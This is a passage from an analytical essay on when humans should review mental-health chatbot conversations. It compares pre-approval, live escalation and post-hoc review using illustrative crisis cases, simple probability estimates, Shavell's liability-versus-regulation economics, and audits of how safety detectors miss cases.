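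Glasner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study of Sona. The app's warning that a clinician might call may have led some participants to report less than they felt. The researchers suggest reserving direct contact for more serious disclosures. The chatbot could start by asking the officer what he fears would happen if he told someone, then help him find a confidential service.

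### The six cases side by side

| Case | Pre-approval | Live escalation | Post-hoc review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit disclosure at 3 a.m. | Caught, if she waits for the reply | Caught, if someone reaches her in time | Missed that night |
| Delusion over weeks | Missed, if the reviewer judges each reply alone | Missed, unless software adds up signs over time | Caught, if someone reads the chats together, but perhaps late |
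| Indirect question after a loss | Caught, if the reviewer reads the whole chat and makes the connection | Often missed | Often missed, or caught too late |
| Dark humor | Usually recognized as a joke, after a delay | Made worse by a false alarm | Too late for him, but can prevent later false alarms |
| Friendly diet advice | Caught, if the reviewer knows her history | Missed, if the detector reads only her messages | Caught after she has read it, when a correction may still help |
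| Disclosure made because no human was listening | Made worse, because he says nothing | Made worse, if he fears a call | Caught, but contacting him may destroy his trust |

### How likely is oversight to help?

For a person in danger, a simple model multiplies three chances:

chance that oversight helps = chance of detection × chance that a human makes contact before the harm × chance that contact helps

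Each chance applies only to people who got past the previous step. For the student at 3 a.m., assume live escalation with a detector that checks every message. Put the chance of detection at 90%, a little below Sona's perfect score on explicit test conversations, because real ones are messier. For contact, use the 42% of people with alerts whom Sona's clinicians reached in the second phase of their study. The chance that contact helps is unknown, so start with 50%:

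0.90 × 0.42 × 0.50 ≈ 0.19

Under these assumptions, oversight would help about one such student in five. The 42% is probably too high for her case, because it includes everyone the clinicians eventually reached, whether or not the same delay would have been too long for her. It also comes mostly from people in much less danger than she is.

Sona's clinicians also had weekends off. If a crisis is equally likely on any night and nobody responds on two nights out of seven, the result falls from 19% to about 14%.

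| Chance that contact helps | Oversight helps, if every contact comes in time | Oversight helps, if only half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 11% | 6% |
| 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 80% | 30% | 15% |

The last factor is the least known, and the result is proportional to it. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of research on easily accessible help, covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call, but they measured it in different ways. The callers had also chosen to call, whereas the student would be answering an unexpected call from a company.

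The study of deaths after the 988 crisis line launched doesn't provide the missing number either. Deaths fell furthest below projection in the states that used 988 most, but AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that they were also 10.6% below projection in the ten states where answered calls grew least. Other causes may therefore explain much of the fall. Contact could also harm some people, for example if it leads to a frightening police visit.

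In the model, perfect detection would raise the student's chance only from 19% to 21%, while doubling the contact rate would raise it to 38%. A company that already has a good detector should therefore work on reaching people.

Pre-approval has an advantage here because the reviewer doesn't need to find the student. Suppose the reviewer recognizes the danger in 95% of such messages and 70% of people wait for the reply, though both figures are guesses. If contact again helps half the time, pre-approval would help about 33% of these people (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50). Live escalation could gain some of this advantage if the reviewer wrote to the student in the chat.

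### Choosing when to step in

Lawmakers face a similar choice between preventing a danger and dealing with its results. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares safety rules, which apply before an accident, with liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. He argues that the choice depends on four things:

1. whether the authorities or the people running the risk know more about it
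2. whether those people could pay for the harm
3. whether they might escape a lawsuit
4. how much each method costs to run.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell adds a stage between the two, when somebody has done something dangerous but may not yet have caused harm. The three stages roughly match pre-approval, live escalation and post-hoc review. His examples show why the cost of prevention varies. A fence is a cheap way to keep people from polluting a reservoir, but putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving would be far too expensive. Pre-approval is similarly cheap for a fixed script, which is approved once, but far too expensive for a general assistant if every reply needs approval.

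For chatbots, five questions help decide when a human should step in.

The student may come to harm within minutes, so reviewing her conversation the next day is a poor safeguard. The engineer's delusion takes weeks to develop, so reviewers have time to read his conversations carefully.

**Can anyone undo the harm?** A company can correct a bad lunch plan or apologize for an unnecessary call, but it can't reverse a death. The harder a harm is to repair, the more delay and false alarms are worth accepting to prevent it.

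If a single message reveals the danger, a detector or a reviewer can act on it immediately. If the danger appears only across many messages, somebody has to look at them together. This resembles Shavell's argument that authorities who can't tell in advance which acts are dangerous do better to wait for evidence. With the engineer, the evidence builds up while the company can still reach him, so it doesn't have to wait until he is in a hospital.

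A clinic with 20 conversations a day can have a clinician approve each reply or watch the chats live. A general assistant has too many conversations for that, so it needs software to choose which conversations people review.

A human can't step in by phone during the conversation if the company has no number for the person, or if the person won't answer. A company with anonymous users has to rely on what happens inside the chat, so the quality of the chatbot's own reply matters more.

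Liability can prevent harm because people take more care when they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Reading old transcripts, by contrast, does not make a chatbot safer unless the company uses them to correct it, and a company may not bother if failures cost it little money.

Shavell argues that the threat of lawsuits deters a company too little when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a small company saves $5 million by having no reviewers at night, and this creates a 10% chance of $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, twice the saving. But if the company has only $30 million, its expected loss from lawsuits is at most 10% of that, or $3 million, so it still gains by cutting the night shift. A $10 million fine for leaving the night shift empty would remove that incentive if it were certain to be imposed, even if nobody had yet come to harm. Lawmakers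 therefore have more reason to require staffing in advance from small companies than from those that could pay for the harm they cause.

### When one timing covers for another

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set perfect rules, and people who cause harm may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Combining timings can help for similar reasons. A live detector could find the student at 3 a.m., while clinicians who read a sample of chats each week could notice that the chatbot keeps giving out diet plans. The company could then hold such plans for approval when a user has mentioned an eating disorder.

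A later check helps only if it can find what the earlier one missed. Suppose a live detector misses 20% of people in danger. If reviewers later read only the conversations it flagged, the company will still miss 20%, and its records will show no missed cases. If a separate detector checks every conversation and also misses 20%, the two together will miss 4% (0.20 × 0.20) if their mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same indirect hints, the true figure will be closer to 20%.

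In Sona's study, for example, Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many disclosures the detector missed. Clinicians looked for suicidal thoughts that the software had failed to escalate and found no further cases that needed an alert. But they checked only participants who had already reported such thoughts on the questionnaire or set off an alert in conversation. In the second phase, that left out 478 of the 650 participants.

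The Ash audit was better designed, because a separate language model searched for cases that the live monitor had missed. Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read the random sample without knowing what either system had decided. The auditing model had flagged all six real cases in that sample, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The audit covered only suicide and self-harm, so neither system checked for harmful diet advice or a growing delusion.

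Using models from different companies may help less than expected. The three leading models compared in *aipsy-judge* rarely disagreed about signs of crisis. They may have agreed because they were right or because they made the same mistakes.

Grow Therapy's random sample of unflagged conversations avoids part of this problem. Scult and colleagues also report that clinicians were less likely to find a problem in a low-scoring conversation if the live safety system had intervened. In many of these cases, the intervention had steered the conversation in a better direction. Reviewers with limited time may therefore learn more from low-scoring conversations in which the live system did not intervene.

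Even a large random sample contains only what people wrote. It would miss the police officer's suicidal thoughts if he had kept them to himself because he knew about the reviewers. To learn how many people hold back, a company would have to ask them another way, such as through an anonymous survey run by an outside organization.
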